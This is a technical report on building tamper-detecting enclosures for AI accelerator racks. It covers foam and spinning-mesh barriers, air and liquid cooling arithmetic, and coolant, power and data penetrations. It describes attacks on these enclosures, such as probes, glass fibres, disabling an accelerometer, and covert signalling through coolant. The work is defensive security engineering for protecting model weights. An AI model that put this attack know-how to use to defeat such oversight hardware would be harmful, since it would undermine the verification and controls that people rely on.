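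The foam's air resistance is manageable. A flat panel of coarse aluminium foam 2 cm thick would cause a pressure drop of 150 to 200 Pa, but folding the foam like the paper in a car's air filter can triple its area. The air then passes through at a third of the speed, and the drop falls to 20 or 30 Pa. Dust clogs the foam, and rough cleaning might set off the alarm, but an ordinary replaceable filter in front would catch most of the dust.

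Whether radio can sense tampering within the foam is harder to judge, because foam that shields well also blocks the sensing signal. Coarse foam has pores of about 2.5 mm. Waves at ordinary Wi-Fi frequencies are 5 to 12 cm long and fade within the first pore or two, much as they do in a honeycomb. A radio inside the enclosure would therefore measure mainly the foam's inner surface, and a fibre pushed in from outside would go undetected until it emerged there. Much higher frequencies would penetrate further, but some of the signal could then escape, and movements outside could disturb the measurement. A foam with a thin, poorly conducting coating might let waves travel most of the way through but die out before the far side.

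The radio could also monitor the space behind the foam. Götte and Scheuermann describe earlier work by Tobisch and colleagues, who put a Wi-Fi transceiver in a conductive enclosure and measured the reflections. A small disturbance anywhere inside should alter the pattern, so a tool would set off the alarm as it left the foam. Götte and Scheuermann expect this method to be cheaper than fine mesh and to protect a larger volume, but with weaker and less predictable guarantees. Petrie and Aarne note that the radio prototype they cite has been tested only with metallic probes. To get through foam, an attacker would choose a glass fibre a fraction of a millimetre thick, which reflects far less than a metal needle.

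Fans make radio sensing harder because their moving blades keep changing the reflections. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025) identifies internal fan movement as a disturbance and reports that adding a panel with electronically switchable reflections improved sensitivity and robustness. A simpler measure for an AI server is to put the fans outside the boundary, where they can pull air through the foam without disturbing the radio.

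### The inertial HSM

Götte and Scheuermann solve the airflow problem differently. In their inertial HSM, a coarse mesh on ordinary circuit boards spins around a stationary computer. Given time, an attacker with a soldering iron could bridge the traces of a coarse mesh, but not while it is spinning. Only the mesh and its monitoring circuit rotate. Power and data reach the computer through a hollow shaft.

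The rotating mesh only has to sweep over every part of the computer once per turn, so it can consist of strips with long gaps between them. Air flows through the gaps to an ordinary heatsink, so the limit of roughly 30 W that Götte and Scheuermann estimate for an epoxy wall no longer applies. They suggest that a later version could shape the mesh to work as the cooling fan.

Each gap passes any one place in a moment. At 1,000 revolutions per minute (rpm) and 10 cm from the axis, a strip moves at about 10 m/s, so a gap 5 cm wide passes in 5 milliseconds. A strip would hit any tool left in the gap for longer. A laser beam could still pass between the strips, and radio waves leak all the time. Götte and Scheuermann accept that spinning gives no inherent protection against such contactless attacks. They would use shielding, electrical filters on the cables, and enough distance between the processor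 and the mesh that an attacker cannot bring an antenna close.

The attacker's obvious move is to stop the mesh, so the device must notice any braking. Götte and Scheuermann reject a magnetic or optical speed sensor on the shaft because someone could fool it from outside. They also reject relying on the motor's own speed signal, since an attacker who cut the mesh loose from the shaft would leave the motor spinning normally. They put an accelerometer on the rotating part instead. Its reading depends on speed and radius:

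a = ω² × r

Here ω is the rotation speed in radians per second and r is the distance from the axis. At 1,000 rpm and 10 cm, the acceleration is about 1,100 m/s², or a little over 100 g. Halving the speed cuts the reading to a quarter, a change any commercial accelerometer can detect.

Götte and Scheuermann chose 1,000 rpm to prevent what they call the swivel chair attack, in which a person rotates along with the mesh so that it appears to stand still. A human body is at least 20 cm thick, so even someone centred on the axis has parts 10 cm away from it. People tolerate about 20 g for a few seconds. Multiplying that by five for safety gives 100 g, which corresponds to about 1,000 rpm at 10 cm.

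A robot could still rotate with the mesh. To keep a tool within a 5 mm window for ten seconds, it would have to match the mesh's speed to within 0.048 rpm, or about 50 parts per million. Götte and Scheuermann think this would need a motor that tracks the mesh optically, which seems well within reach of a state laboratory. A harder problem is that the computer inside stands still, so a small hole in the moving mesh is useless. The robot would have to disable and cut away enough mesh for a stationary probe to get in, while working under 100 g of acceleration. They estimate that building such a robot is infeasible, given how much manual skill ordinary soldering takes. However, they report no attempt to build one, and they assume an attacker who has full documentation and may spend months on a single device.

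An attacker might also open the accelerometer's package with a laser that tracks the rotation, then glue the tiny moving part in place so that the reading never changes. To counter this, the device can occasionally vary its speed and check that the reading changes to match.

The mesh must keep turning even without outside power. Götte and Scheuermann allow 10 W for the motor, which they consider a high estimate, since a large industrial fan 25 cm across draws 6.6 W. At 10 W, a large laptop battery of 100 watt-hours would last ten hours, and a 48-hour courier delivery would need five to ten of them. Conventional HSMs also carry large backup batteries, but their monitoring circuits draw so little power that manufacturers can use non-replaceable ones. An inertial HSM would probably need a rechargeable battery. The spinning mesh itself can store enough energy to cover interruptions of a few seconds.

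Vibration should cause few false triggers because the sensor normally reads about 100 g. By comparison, the 2011 Tohoku earthquake reached about 0.3 g, and accelerations above 10 g in a car's frame correspond to a crash at 30 km/h or more. The device also avoids the resin that makes conventional HSMs impossible to repair, so an authorized technician could stop it and replace a worn bearing.

Götte and Scheuermann's prototype demonstrated the mechanics and the electronics. It had room for a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a credit card, and a hobby drone motor drove it. Solar cells on the rotor drew power from a stationary lamp, and infrared light carried data in both directions. The device vibrated, but it exceeded 1,000 rpm with its frame clamped to a workbench. Above 300 rpm, the corrected accelerometer readings matched theory to within 0.5%.

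Götte and Scheuermann report no attempt to attack the prototype and no thermal measurements. For the accelerometer tests, they removed the vertical strips that join the top and bottom of the mesh. These strips would sweep around the computer and leave gaps for air. The researchers say the payload space is too small for a server mainboard and the mesh still needs to be optimized for security.

The shaft is the weak point because the mesh moves slowly near the axis and the shaft makes an opening through which an attacker could insert a probe. The prototype's designers accepted this weakness and used a brass tube only 6 mm wide, which leaves little room for tools. For a finished product, they propose a second, independently spinning disc inside the first, or a compound motion with no fixed axis. Either would add moving parts and at least one more circuit to monitor.

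### Scaling the spinning mesh to a server

A mesh that spins around a DGX H100 must be about 60 cm in diameter to clear the server's corners. That is wider than the 45 cm between the rails of a standard rack, and it takes up more than 13 rack units instead of eight. NVIDIA recommends four of these servers per rack, but only three would fit with the mesh around them, and they would need a wider cabinet.

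The required speed is modest because acceleration increases with radius. At 30 cm from the axis, 550 rpm is enough for 100 g. But the strips would be 90 cm long, and at that speed the bending stress in a strip of circuit board 1.6 mm thick, held only at its ends, would be about 700 megapascals. Ordinary board material breaks at around 400 megapascals. Reinforcing hoops every 30 cm would reduce the stress ninefold.

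The motor needs more power too. For fans of similar shape, power grows with the cube of the speed and the fifth power of the diameter. Scaling the 10 W estimate from a 25 cm fan gives roughly 130 W at 550 rpm. A battery that runs the motor for ten hours would need to hold 1.3 kilowatt-hours, making it bulky but affordable compared with a 10 kW server.

The shaft scales worst because it must pass through the rotating mesh and support the stationary server, which weighs 130 kg. A steel tube about 5 cm across could hold the server from one end, but it would be eight times as wide as the prototype's shaft, and the cables inside would have to fill the bore to keep tools out. The server also takes in air at the front and exhausts it at the back, so the ends of the cage need gaps as well. Strips at the ends would move at 17 m/s near the rim but under 3 m/s next to the tube, 5 cm from the axis.

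A cage around each GPU would avoid most of these mechanical problems. A 1,200 W chip needs only about 130 square centimetres of opening, which a cage not much larger than the prototype could provide. But GPUs that train a model together exchange data constantly. Petrie and Aarne say the fast link of one H100 carries 900 gigabytes a second, and all of that data would have to pass through the shaft. They also point out that short cables between accelerators reduce delay and cost, which is a reason to pack them densely. So a small cage suits a single accelerator running a modest model better than a training cluster.

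This arithmetic doesn't rule out a server-sized cage, but no one appears to have demonstrated a working one. In a talk on the design, Götte and Scheuermann listed a rack-mounted, high-power prototype as future work.

### Air outside an inner module

Commercial rack-mounted HSMs already use fans, but they keep the air away from the secrets. Thales' Luna appliance is a ventilated box with an HSM inside. According to Thales' *System Behavior with Hardware Tamper Events*, staff can undo a thumbscrew and clean the front air filter without consequence, and Thales encourages them to. Behind the filter, a panel holds the fans in place. Opening that panel with a screwdriver triggers a tamper response, just as removing the lid does.

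The HSM then destroys its Master Tamper Key, which encrypts everything else on it, and stops responding. After a restart, the HSM can rebuild the key from two parts stored inside it, and the stored data is still there. This mild response makes sense for an outer box, because someone who reaches past the fans has still not opened the HSM.

Entrust uses a similar arrangement in its HSM. Entrust's *Physical security of the HSM* describes baffles behind the vents to keep people from inserting objects, and a seal and tamper switches on the lid. The boundary certified to FIPS 140 Level 3 surrounds only the internal module, so the vents are outside it.

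This arrangement works because an HSM's secrets fit in a part that gives off little heat. In an accelerator, the chip that produces the heat also handles the secrets, so sealing only a small module and letting air flow freely over the GPUs would leave the model weights exposed.

The Luna's fan bay is relevant to the design of a larger enclosure because fans wear out. NVIDIA's (2025) service manual for the DGX H100 includes instructions for replacing the front fan modules. If the boundary enclosed those fans, each replacement would require opening it, and in the harsher designs the tamper response would destroy eight GPUs. Putting the fans outside the boundary would avoid this and keep the blades away from any radio sensor. But the owner could then stop the fans and let the server overheat, so the enclosure would need to shut the GPUs down safely before the heat damaged its sensors or set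 off the alarm.

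## Carrying the heat out with liquid

A liquid-cooled machine can send its heat out through pipes instead of vents, because a litre of water absorbs about 3,500 times as much heat as a litre of air for each degree it warms. Premise 4, that moving heat by liquid still needs openings, is true of today's data centres, where coolant flows from outside the rack to the chips and back, though the openings are hundreds of times smaller than air vents. The enclosure needs no openings for coolant if the coolant near the chips stays inside permanently and passes its heat to outside water through a metal wall. Neither arrangement hits a thermal limit at 100 kW. The harder problem with the sealed version is keeping the pumps and coolant working for years in a box that nobody should open.

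### How much coolant a rack needs

The formula used for air, P = ρ × c × V × ΔT, also works for liquids. Water has a density of about 1,000 kg per cubic metre and a specific heat of about 4,180 J per kilogram per kelvin. Removing one kilowatt with a 10 K temperature rise therefore takes 1,000 / (1,000 × 4,180 × 10) = 0.000024 cubic metres a second, or 1.4 litres a minute. At 1.5 m/s, an ordinary speed for water in pipes, that flow needs an opening of about 16 square millimetres.

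Air needs about 110 square centimetres of flow area to carry the same kilowatt, some 700 times as much as water, even with a 15 K rise and a speed of 5 m/s. *Energy-Aware Computing in the Year 2026* (2026) says liquids have up to four times the thermal capacity of air, which is right per kilogram. Water is also about 800 times denser, which accounts for the rest of its advantage.

The table applies the same calculation to larger boundaries. An enclosure needs one pipe for incoming coolant and one for outgoing coolant, just as it needs two vents for air.

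| Boundary around | Heat | Water flow | Bore of each pipe | Each air opening for the same heat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One GB200 GPU | 1.2 kW | 1.7 L/min | 5 mm | 130 cm² |
| GPUs and CPUs of a GB300 compute tray | 6.2 kW | 9 L/min | 11 mm | 680 cm² |
| A 120 kW rack | 120 kW | 170 L/min | 5 cm | 1.3 m² |
| A Vera Rubin rack at full power | 227 kW | 330 L/min | 7 cm | 2.5 m² |

Published specifications come close to these figures. The server maker QCT (2025) gives a flow of up to 130 L/min for a GB200 rack whose coolant carries 115 kW. For that load, the formula gives 165 L/min at a 10 K rise. At 130 L/min, the coolant would warm by about 13 K, which is within QCT's limits of 45 °C at the inlet and 65 °C at the outlet.

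Lenovo lists the flow and pressure drop for the GB300 rack at five supply temperatures. The last two columns below are calculated from these figures, assuming plain water, 118 kW of heat and pumps that are 50% efficient.

| Supply temperature | Flow | Pressure drop across the rack | Outlet temperature | Pump power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 °C | 59 L/min | 16 kPa | 54 °C | 30 W |
| 30 °C | 71 L/min | 22 kPa | 54 °C | 50 W |
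| 35 °C | 89 L/min | 34 kPa | 54 °C | 100 W |
| 40 °C | 119 L/min | 59 kPa | 54 °C | 230 W |
| 45 °C | 177 L/min | 127 kPa | 55 °C | 750 W |

At 45 °C the formula predicts 169 L/min, within 5% of Lenovo's figure. The outlet temperature barely changes from row to row, so the specified flows seem chosen to keep the outgoing coolant near 55 °C. NVIDIA's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub* gives the same temperatures for the Rubin generation, 45 °C in and roughly 55 °C out. Rubin's coolant is a quarter propylene glycol, so it carries slightly less heat than water and needs about 5% more flow.

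Real pipes can also be narrower than the table suggests. Lenovo specifies a one-inch coupling between the rack and its coolant supply. If one coupling carries the whole 177 L/min, the water moves through it at nearly 6 m/s. Faster flow increases the pressure drop and wears the pipe, but it would halve the diameter of the hole in the enclosure.

### The part of the rack that air still cools

Most liquid-cooled racks still need some air cooling. QCT gives an air-cooled load of 17 kW for a GB200 rack, mainly from drives and network cards, which are cooled by a fan in each compute tray. For the GB300 rack, Lenovo gives a liquid-cooled load of 118 kW and an air-cooled load of 18 kW in an interactive model, but its guide implies an air-cooled load of 13.5 kW.

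To remove 18 kW by air, 13% of the total heat, each opening would have to be about 2,000 square centimetres. The pipe that brings in coolant for the other 118 kW has a bore of about 20 square centimetres, a hundredth of that area. Liquid cooling adds little security to a rack that also has vents that large.

A designer can reduce this remaining heat by leaving the shelves that convert mains power to direct current outside the boundary. They are about 97% efficient, so in a 135 kW rack they give off roughly 4 kW. A radiator can absorb much of the rest. According to water-cooling standards published by Lenovo, coolant captures 80 to 85% of a system's heat without a radiator on the rack's rear door, and 95 to 100% with one. Inside a sealed enclosure, the fans could recirculate the trapped air through such a radiator.

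The Rubin generation avoids the problem because NVIDIA also cools the smaller components with liquid. The servers have no fans, so their front panels are solid instead of perforated. These panels would not stop a determined attacker, but a designer could cover them with tamper-detecting mesh without blocking airflow.

### From the chip to the outside air

The coolant warms as it passes through the cold plates, so the order in which it reaches the chips matters. *Generative Design for Direct-to-Chip Liquid Cooling for Data Centers* (2026) models a Blackwell GPU at 1,200 W beside a CPU at 300 W, with the coolant reaching the GPU first because GPUs usually tolerate a smaller temperature rise.

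Coolant from the cold plates leaves the tray through a quick-disconnect coupling, which closes itself when someone pulls the tray out. It then flows through a manifold, a vertical steel pipe at the back of the rack that serves every tray, to a coolant distribution unit (CDU). The CDU contains pumps and a heat exchanger, a stack of thin metal plates that separate two liquids. The Open Compute Project (OCP), which sets shared standards for data-centre hardware, defines the technology cooling system as the circuit from the CDU through the manifold and the equipment and back. This is a secondary loop, a closed circuit that transfers its heat to another liquid without mixing with it.

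The CDU transfers the heat to the building's water, known as facility water. *From Grid to Chip* (2026) describes the heat's path from there through chillers and cooling towers. NVIDIA prefers dry coolers, which are large outdoor radiators, and says that with coolant at 45 °C they can remove the heat without chillers for most of the year in many climates. For buildings without facility water, QCT and others sell cabinets that transfer the heat to room air.

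Each step in this chain adds to the chip's temperature. *Modeling Liquid-Cooled Data Centers in EnergyPlus* (2026) estimates the peak chip temperature with a single sum:

T_chip = T_supply + P × R

T_supply is the temperature of the coolant entering the rack, P is the power, and R is the thermal resistance from the chip to that coolant. To stay within the 60 K allowance used earlier, a 1,400 W GPU needs an R of at most 60 / 1,400 = 0.043 K/W. If the incoming coolant is 5 K warmer, the chip runs 5 K hotter, and the operator would have to cut the GPU's power by 8% or supply colder water to compensate.

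### Pipes through the boundary

The simpler of the two liquid designs that Petrie and Aarne describe runs the coolant pipes straight through the enclosure wall. The pipes barely raise the chips' temperature, and the coolant distribution unit (CDU) stays outside, where staff can replace its pumps, filters and heat exchanger. Tools and signals could also get in through the pipes, so Petrie and Aarne suggest a protective layer that lets liquid through, similar to the metal foam they propose for air, but they don't specify its design.

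Such a layer would add little pressure drop. The drop across a coarse foam grows with the density of the fluid and roughly with the square of its speed. The flat panel that causes a drop of 150 to 200 Pa in air at 5 m/s would therefore cause roughly 13 kPa in water at 1.5 m/s. One plug at the inlet and one at the outlet would together add about 26 kPa, a fifth of the drop that Lenovo lists for the whole rack at 45 °C. The pumps would need about 150 W more, or about 40 W more if the plugs had twice the area.

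Fine tubes would also work. About 280 tubes with a 3 mm bore could replace a 5 cm pipe, and a bundle 10 cm long would cause a pressure drop of about 3 kPa. Bends would increase the drop, but the bundle could have several before it resisted the flow as much as the foam does. Neither the foam nor the tubes should clog easily, because their openings are a few millimetres wide. The channels in a cold plate are typically about a tenth of a millimetre wide, and operators already have to filter the coolant for those.

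Leaks are harder to deal with. If each of the 27 trays in a GB300 rack has one supply and one return coupling, a boundary around the rack encloses 54 couplings and their seals. Lenovo offers drip trays and leak detectors, and a technician who gets the alarm opens the rack. With a sealed enclosure, the technician can only close a valve outside. The valve has to close quickly, because the CDU keeps pumping and a burst hose could spill up to 3 litres a second onto the electronics. Closing the valve stops the cooling for all 72 GPUs unless the designer adds a valve for every tray.

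If the coolant stops flowing, a chip at 1,200 W warms by several degrees a second, because the cold plate and the coolant in it store little heat. An owner could stop the flow by closing a valve. The enclosure must measure the flow and switch the GPUs off within a few seconds of losing it. It should treat the loss as a cooling fault, because if it responded as it would to tampering, any pump failure in the building could destroy a rack.

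### A sealed loop inside the boundary

In Petrie and Aarne's alternative, the coolant around the chips never leaves the enclosure. It circulates in a closed loop and transfers its heat through a metal wall to outside water, in a liquid-to-liquid exchanger on the enclosure's boundary. The pipe that brings in the outside water ends at that wall and does not continue to the cold plates.

The exchanger must be larger if the temperature difference between the two liquids has to be smaller. A compact plate exchanger typically transfers about 5,000 W per square metre for each kelvin of difference. Moving 118 kW with a 5 K difference therefore takes 118,000 / (5,000 × 5) = 4.7 square metres of plate. Plates a couple of millimetres apart would fit that area into about 12 litres, slightly less than the volume of one compute tray. A 2 K difference would take about 30 litres.

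The 5 K is a penalty only if the exchanger is an additional one. An ordinary rack already has an exchanger between its coolant and the facility water, in the CDU, and Lenovo supports CDUs mounted in the rack. If the boundary encloses such a unit and facility water flows directly to it, the heat crosses the same number of exchangers as before and the chips run no hotter. Supermicro's *SuperCluster GB200 NVL72* (2025) lists a 250 kW unit for its GB200 rack, about twice what a GB300 rack needs.

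Many data centres instead have one CDU for a row of racks, where the sealed loop adds a second heat exchanger. To keep 45 °C at the cold plates, the operator must supply 40 °C at the wall. NVIDIA cites an industry estimate that each degree of warmer chiller water saves about 4% of cooling energy, so in a building that relies on chillers, the 5 K difference might raise the cooling bill by about a fifth. A building that already supplies coolant at 30 °C can accept 35 °C inside. According to Lenovo's table, the rack then needs 89 L/min instead of 71, and about 50 W more pump power.

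One of Petrie and Aarne's design goals is that the enclosure should not significantly increase thermal resistance. Losing 5 K of a 60 K allowance probably meets this goal.

The exchanger's large area also keeps the heat flux through its plates low, at about 2.5 W per square centimetre, against about 75 W on the back of a 1,200 W Blackwell GPU, which spreads its heat over two large dies. A polyimide film 0.025 mm thick would add a temperature difference of about 95 to 155 K between that GPU and its cold plate, but only 3 to 5 K between the plates of the exchanger. Conventional mesh could therefore continue across the surface where the heat leaves. However, an exchanger with a sensor laminated into 4.7 square metres of folded plate would be a custom part, and the film would have to survive years of hot water, pressure and vibration. A designer might do better to give the exchanger double walls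 and monitor the space between them for moisture.

A sealed loop needs its own pumps. Pushing 177 L/min through the rack's 127 kPa pressure drop, plus perhaps 30 kPa in the exchanger, takes about 930 W at 50% efficiency. That is 0.7% of the rack's power, and most of it replaces pumping that the outside CDU would otherwise do. If the coolant enters the cold plates at 40 °C, the pump power falls to about 300 W.

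Pump wear is a greater concern than power. QCT's cooling cabinet holds up to three pumps but needs only two, and staff can replace one while the others run. Staff can do the same with the two pumps in Supermicro's CDU. A sealed enclosure can hold spare pumps, but nobody can replace one that fails. Suppose that each pump can cool the rack alone and has a 10% chance of failing within five years. If failures are independent, a rack with two pumps has a 1% chance of losing both, and a rack with three has a 0.1% chance of losing all of them. Among 1,000 racks, an average of ten would lose all their pumps if each had two, and one if each had three. Dirty coolant could damage every pump in a rack at once, so the true figures would be higher.

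Some industrial pumps use rotating magnets to drive the impeller through a solid wall. In an enclosure, such a pump would need only the impeller and its bearing inside. The motor and its electronics would sit outside, where staff could replace them. An attacker could then stop the motor, but the enclosure has to handle a loss of cooling anyway.

**Leaks and expansion.** The loop cannot spill more than it contains, which is an advantage over pipes fed from outside. Lenovo does not state how much coolant its rack holds, but it asks customers to have 30-litre tanks on hand for new and discarded coolant, so a few tens of litres is a fair guess. Thirty litres of water expand by about 0.4 litres between 20 °C and 55 °C, so the loop needs an expansion tank. It also needs a reserve, because water slowly escapes through hoses and seals. Two litres would last five years at a loss of about 1 millilitre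 a day.

If the outside water stops but the inner pumps keep running, the same 30 litres absorb the heat, and 118 kW warms the loop by only about 1 °C a second. That would give the enclosure perhaps 10 to 20 seconds to shut the GPUs down, several times longer than when coolant stops in pass-through pipes. *From Grid to Chip* describes building cooling loops as much slower than the swings in AI workloads, so an inner loop cannot rely on them to react to a sudden rise in power.

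**Coolant upkeep.** Coolant degrades as its corrosion inhibitors run out and bacteria grow, and particles collect in the cold plates. Lenovo's standards call for checking the fluid's chemistry continuously, monthly or quarterly, depending on the grade of installation. A closed loop in a data centre still has valves from which staff can draw a sample and add inhibitor, so NVIDIA's statement that its loop "is filled once and runs closed for the life of the facility" does not show that a loop inside a sealed box could go without upkeep.

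Sensors inside the enclosure could monitor the coolant's acidity, conductivity, pressure and level without anyone opening it. Correcting the coolant's chemistry would require either a cartridge that releases inhibitor over the years or a thin service line through the boundary, protected like any other pipe. The loop also has no way to release trapped air, which Lenovo's technicians let out through a bleed valve at the top of the manifold.

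A loop filled at the factory could freeze during shipping. Lenovo ships its rack dry, filled with pressurized nitrogen, and allows storage down to −40 °C in that state. With deionized water inside, the minimum is 5 °C. Lenovo lists 10 °C for the glycol mixture, but this may be a misprint for −10 °C, because glycol lowers the freezing point. A prefilled enclosure would need heated transport or a coolant with more glycol, which carries heat less well. Filling it on site avoids freezing in transit, but someone trusted must then seal the fill port.

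**Repairs.** Petrie and Aarne would prefer never to reopen an enclosure, and they suggest including more accelerators than the system needs so that it can keep working if a few fail. A cooling failure is harder to tolerate, because every GPU depends on some parts of a rack-wide loop. A separate loop with its own small pumps in each tray would limit a failure to four GPUs, but would require 18 sets of pumps and exchangers. The exchanger for a 6.2 kW tray needs only about 0.25 square metres of plate, or 0.6 litres, but even that may be difficult to fit in a tray 4.4 cm high.

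The table compares the options for one GB300 rack.

| | Pipes through the boundary | Sealed loop replacing the rack's CDU | Sealed loop in addition to a row CDU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added chip temperature | About 0 | About 0 | About 5 K, or water 5 K colder |
| Pumps for the chip coolant | Outside, replaceable | Inside | Inside |
| Power of those pumps | About 900 W with foam plugs | About 930 W | About 930 W |
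| Largest possible spill | Unlimited until a valve closes | The loop's contents, perhaps 30 L | The loop's contents, perhaps 30 L |
| Warming after outside flow stops | Several °C a second at the chip | About 1 °C a second in the coolant | About 1 °C a second in the coolant |
| Coolant chemistry | Staff maintain it | Sensors, a cartridge or a service line | Sensors, a cartridge or a service line |

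### Sealed chassis already on sale

Manufacturers already sell computers that run in closed boxes and lose their heat only through liquid. These boxes are built to protect against dust, weather or fluid loss and have no tamper sensors, but the cooling does not depend on the purpose of the box.

The closest example to an AI server is the KUL AI, from the British company Iceotope. Its data sheet, *KUL AI GIGABYTE G293* (2025), describes an ordinary eight-GPU server inside a rack-mounted enclosure three units high. The enclosure holds up to 27 litres of dielectric fluid, which does not conduct electricity and so can touch the components. Each chassis has two pumps, and the building's coolant enters and leaves through hoses at up to 9 L/min. Sensors monitor the fluid's level and temperature and the condition of the pumps.

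The system draws at most 4.3 kW. At 9 L/min, the building's coolant would leave only about 7 K warmer, so that flow could carry considerably more heat. It is less clear whether the inside of the chassis could carry more. If the GPUs drew all 4.3 kW, each would draw about 540 W, well below the 1,400 W of a GB300 GPU. Iceotope lists models such as the plug-in H100, which also draw far less than a GB300. It limits the incoming coolant to 40 °C, 5 K below the limit for NVIDIA's racks.

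Density differs even more. The chassis occupies about 87 litres, which is 50 W per litre of volume, while a GB300 compute tray packs the 6.2 kW of its GPUs and CPUs into less than 15 litres, giving about 420 W per litre. The KUL AI is evidence that a sealed server with its own fluid, pumps and fluid-level monitoring can be a normal product, but not that oil flowing around the parts could cool a kilowatt chip. A designer would more likely use cold plates for that. Iceotope also expects people to open the server, since its data sheet advertises slide rails and removable hoses for servicing.

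In *Delivering a High-Performance Compute for Extreme Edge Environments*, Qureshi, Piotrowski and colleagues tested a different arrangement for Intel and the cooling company Nexalus, which both employ some of the team. They put a server in an enclosure rated IP66 (dust-tight and resistant to strong water jets). Coolant passed through cold plates on the 185 W CPU and 75 W GPU, then through two air-to-liquid exchangers inside the sealed compartment. The server's own fans blew the trapped air through these exchangers, which collected heat from the memory, drives and other parts. The coolant then carried all the heat to a small radiator in a separate, ventilated compartment.

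With outside air at 60 °C and both processors under full load, the CPU stayed at 81 °C and the GPU at 72 °C. The system drew 687 W. Subtracting the two processors' power leaves at most about 430 W that could have gone into the trapped air. Much of that probably came from the fans, because the team had switched the server to its strongest cooling setting for that test. At 50 °C and a gentler setting, the whole system drew 363 W.

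The study's results on trapped air are the most relevant to accelerators. If air removes a tenth of the heat of a 7 kW compute tray, the internal exchangers have to absorb about 700 W, less than twice what they may have handled in this box, which is also one rack unit high. But the chip cooling doesn't scale to accelerator power. The CPU ran 21 K above the outside air at 183 W, and a 1,200 W chip cooled through the same path would run about 137 K above it. A full-size exchanger and facility water would remove most of that gap, as they do in NVL72 racks at more than 1 kW per chip.

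Neither chassis combines a kilowatt-class cold plate with a closed loop that runs for years without service. Iceotope's *Extending 45°C Cooling Beyond NVIDIA’s Rubin AI Factories* describes a CDU as substantial equipment that someone has to size, commission and maintain. Iceotope sells an alternative to CDUs, so it has reason to stress this work, but moving a CDU inside the boundary does mean sealing up a machine that its owners normally service.

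### Coolants that boil

Two-phase cooling boils the coolant at the chip, which absorbs far more heat per kilogram than warming it does. *Energy-Aware Computing in the Year 2026* describes the immersion version, in which the whole board sits in a non-conducting fluid that boils on the silicon and needs almost no pumping. Petrie and Aarne mention speculation that accelerators will move to two-phase cold plates next, and would like enclosures to be compatible with them.

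Cooling with a boiling refrigerant would require a larger outlet pipe through a boundary than cooling with water. A typical refrigerant absorbs about 190 kJ per kilogram as it boils, so removing one kilowatt takes about 5 grams a second, a fifth of the mass of water in the earlier calculation. But the refrigerant leaves as vapour, which at 45 °C takes up roughly 100 times the volume of the liquid. Even at 10 m/s, the vapour pipe needs a cross-section of about 40 square millimetres per kilowatt, more than twice what water needs.

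A sealed two-phase bath is more attractive. The vapour rises, condenses on a surface cooled by outside water and drips back, so the enclosure needs no internal pumps, whose bearings would wear out. But it would have to contain the vapour for years under changing pressure, and the constantly bubbling fluid would disturb any radio sensor monitoring the interior.

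## Coolant lines, power feeds and data cables as attack paths

A sealed coolant loop keeps outside water away from the cold plates, but the rack still needs electricity and must exchange data with the rest of the data centre. Every design therefore has penetrations, and each one is a possible attack path (premise 5). A few conventional HSMs reach FIPS 140 Level 4 despite having a power feed and a data cable, so penetrations alone do not make an enclosure hopeless. An accelerator enclosure must also handle coolant, a much larger current and far more data.

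Engineers can fairly easily keep tools out of the openings for coolant, power and data, and they can filter or detect most disturbances. Information leaks are harder to deal with because engineers can reduce them but not eliminate them. How small a leak must be depends on what the enclosure protects.

### Three ways to misuse a penetration

An attacker can use an opening in the enclosure to insert a tool, extract information, or introduce a disturbance that makes the hardware malfunction or keeps the sensors from detecting tampering.

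| | Tool goes in | Information comes out | Disturbance goes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coolant pipe | Probe or fibre inside the tube | Sound or voltage in the water, slow changes in temperature | Coolant too hot, too cold or stopped |
| Power feed | Probe beside the conductor | Fluctuations in the current | Voltage spikes and dips, loss of supply |
| Data cable | Probe beside the cable | Unencrypted data, timing, hidden signals | Altered or malicious messages |

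Information can leak by accident or because someone sends it. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), a survey by the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes an accidental leak from 2013, in which researchers worked out encryption keys from the high-pitched noise that a computer's power circuits made while it calculated. A deliberate leak, through a hidden transmitter or a program that varies the chip's power draw, can be much faster because the sender picks a strong signal and encodes the data efficiently. A bank with an HSM mostly worries about accidental leaks, but an inspector who distrusts the owner of a data centre has to consider both kinds.

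Governments have long had to protect the same kinds of openings in rooms where staff handle classified information. The Society of American Military Engineers (SAME, 2024) lists Z-shaped ducts and sound baffles for ventilation. Against stray signals, it lists power filters, waveguides (metal tubes too narrow for radio waves to pass) and dielectric breaks (pieces of pipe that don't conduct electricity). Adamo Security's *What does the Tech Spec say about penetrations in SCIFs and SAPFs?* adds steel bars welded six inches (15 cm) apart across larger openings, and ports for inspecting the duct later. Bars at that spacing stop a person but not a needle, so an enclosure needs much finer barriers, though the electrical measures carry over more directly.

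HSM designers put those measures inside the protected boundary. Götte and Scheuermann, whose spinning mesh was described earlier, name the power and data feed-through as one of the few weak spots left when a foil mesh covers the rest of a module. They recommend filters on the inner side of the mesh, where the cables cross it. An attacker could remove a filter on the outside or tap the cable behind it.

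According to the security laboratory atsec (2019), FIPS 140-3 requires built-in protection against abnormal temperature and voltage at Level 4, but at Level 3 it accepts tests of how the module behaves under those conditions instead.

### Coolant lines

A probe in a coolant pipe is less dangerous than one in an air vent. Air flows straight over the circuit boards, but coolant stays inside hoses, manifolds and cold plates, so the probe would have to break through the wall of a hose to reach the boards, and the leak could set off a moisture sensor. The foam or narrow tubes proposed for pass-through pipes would stop most probes at the boundary anyway. An optical fibre laid along the pipe is a greater worry in a verification scheme, because it could connect to a device the owner has hidden inside the enclosure and would not need to reach a chip.

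Voltage signals can travel through the water as well as along the metal pipe. MIRI considers a column of treated water two metres long and one square centimetre in cross-section. Its resistance is about 20 million ohms, but a sensitive receiver could still pick up a 10-millivolt signal at the far end. MIRI's order-of-magnitude estimate of the channel's capacity is about 1.5 Mbit/s, with hundreds of kilobits a second as the cautious end.

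Even that estimate may be high, because the calculation assumes that stray capacitance begins to weaken the signal at about 100 kHz. At 20 million ohms, that requires less than 0.1 picofarads. Two metres of hose near grounded metal would have tens of picofarads, so the signal would weaken at much lower frequencies. But coolant with corrosion inhibitors conducts better than treated water, which raises the rate again. Without countermeasures, the channel probably carries more than a few kilobits a second.

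US rules, as summarized by Adamo Security, call for pipes to be grounded or to have a non-conductive break, but the water inside still conducts across a break. In a pipe with a 5 cm bore, 15 cm of the same treated water has a resistance of only about 75,000 ohms. MIRI therefore wants both the water and the pipe grounded to the enclosure wall, preferably at different spots.

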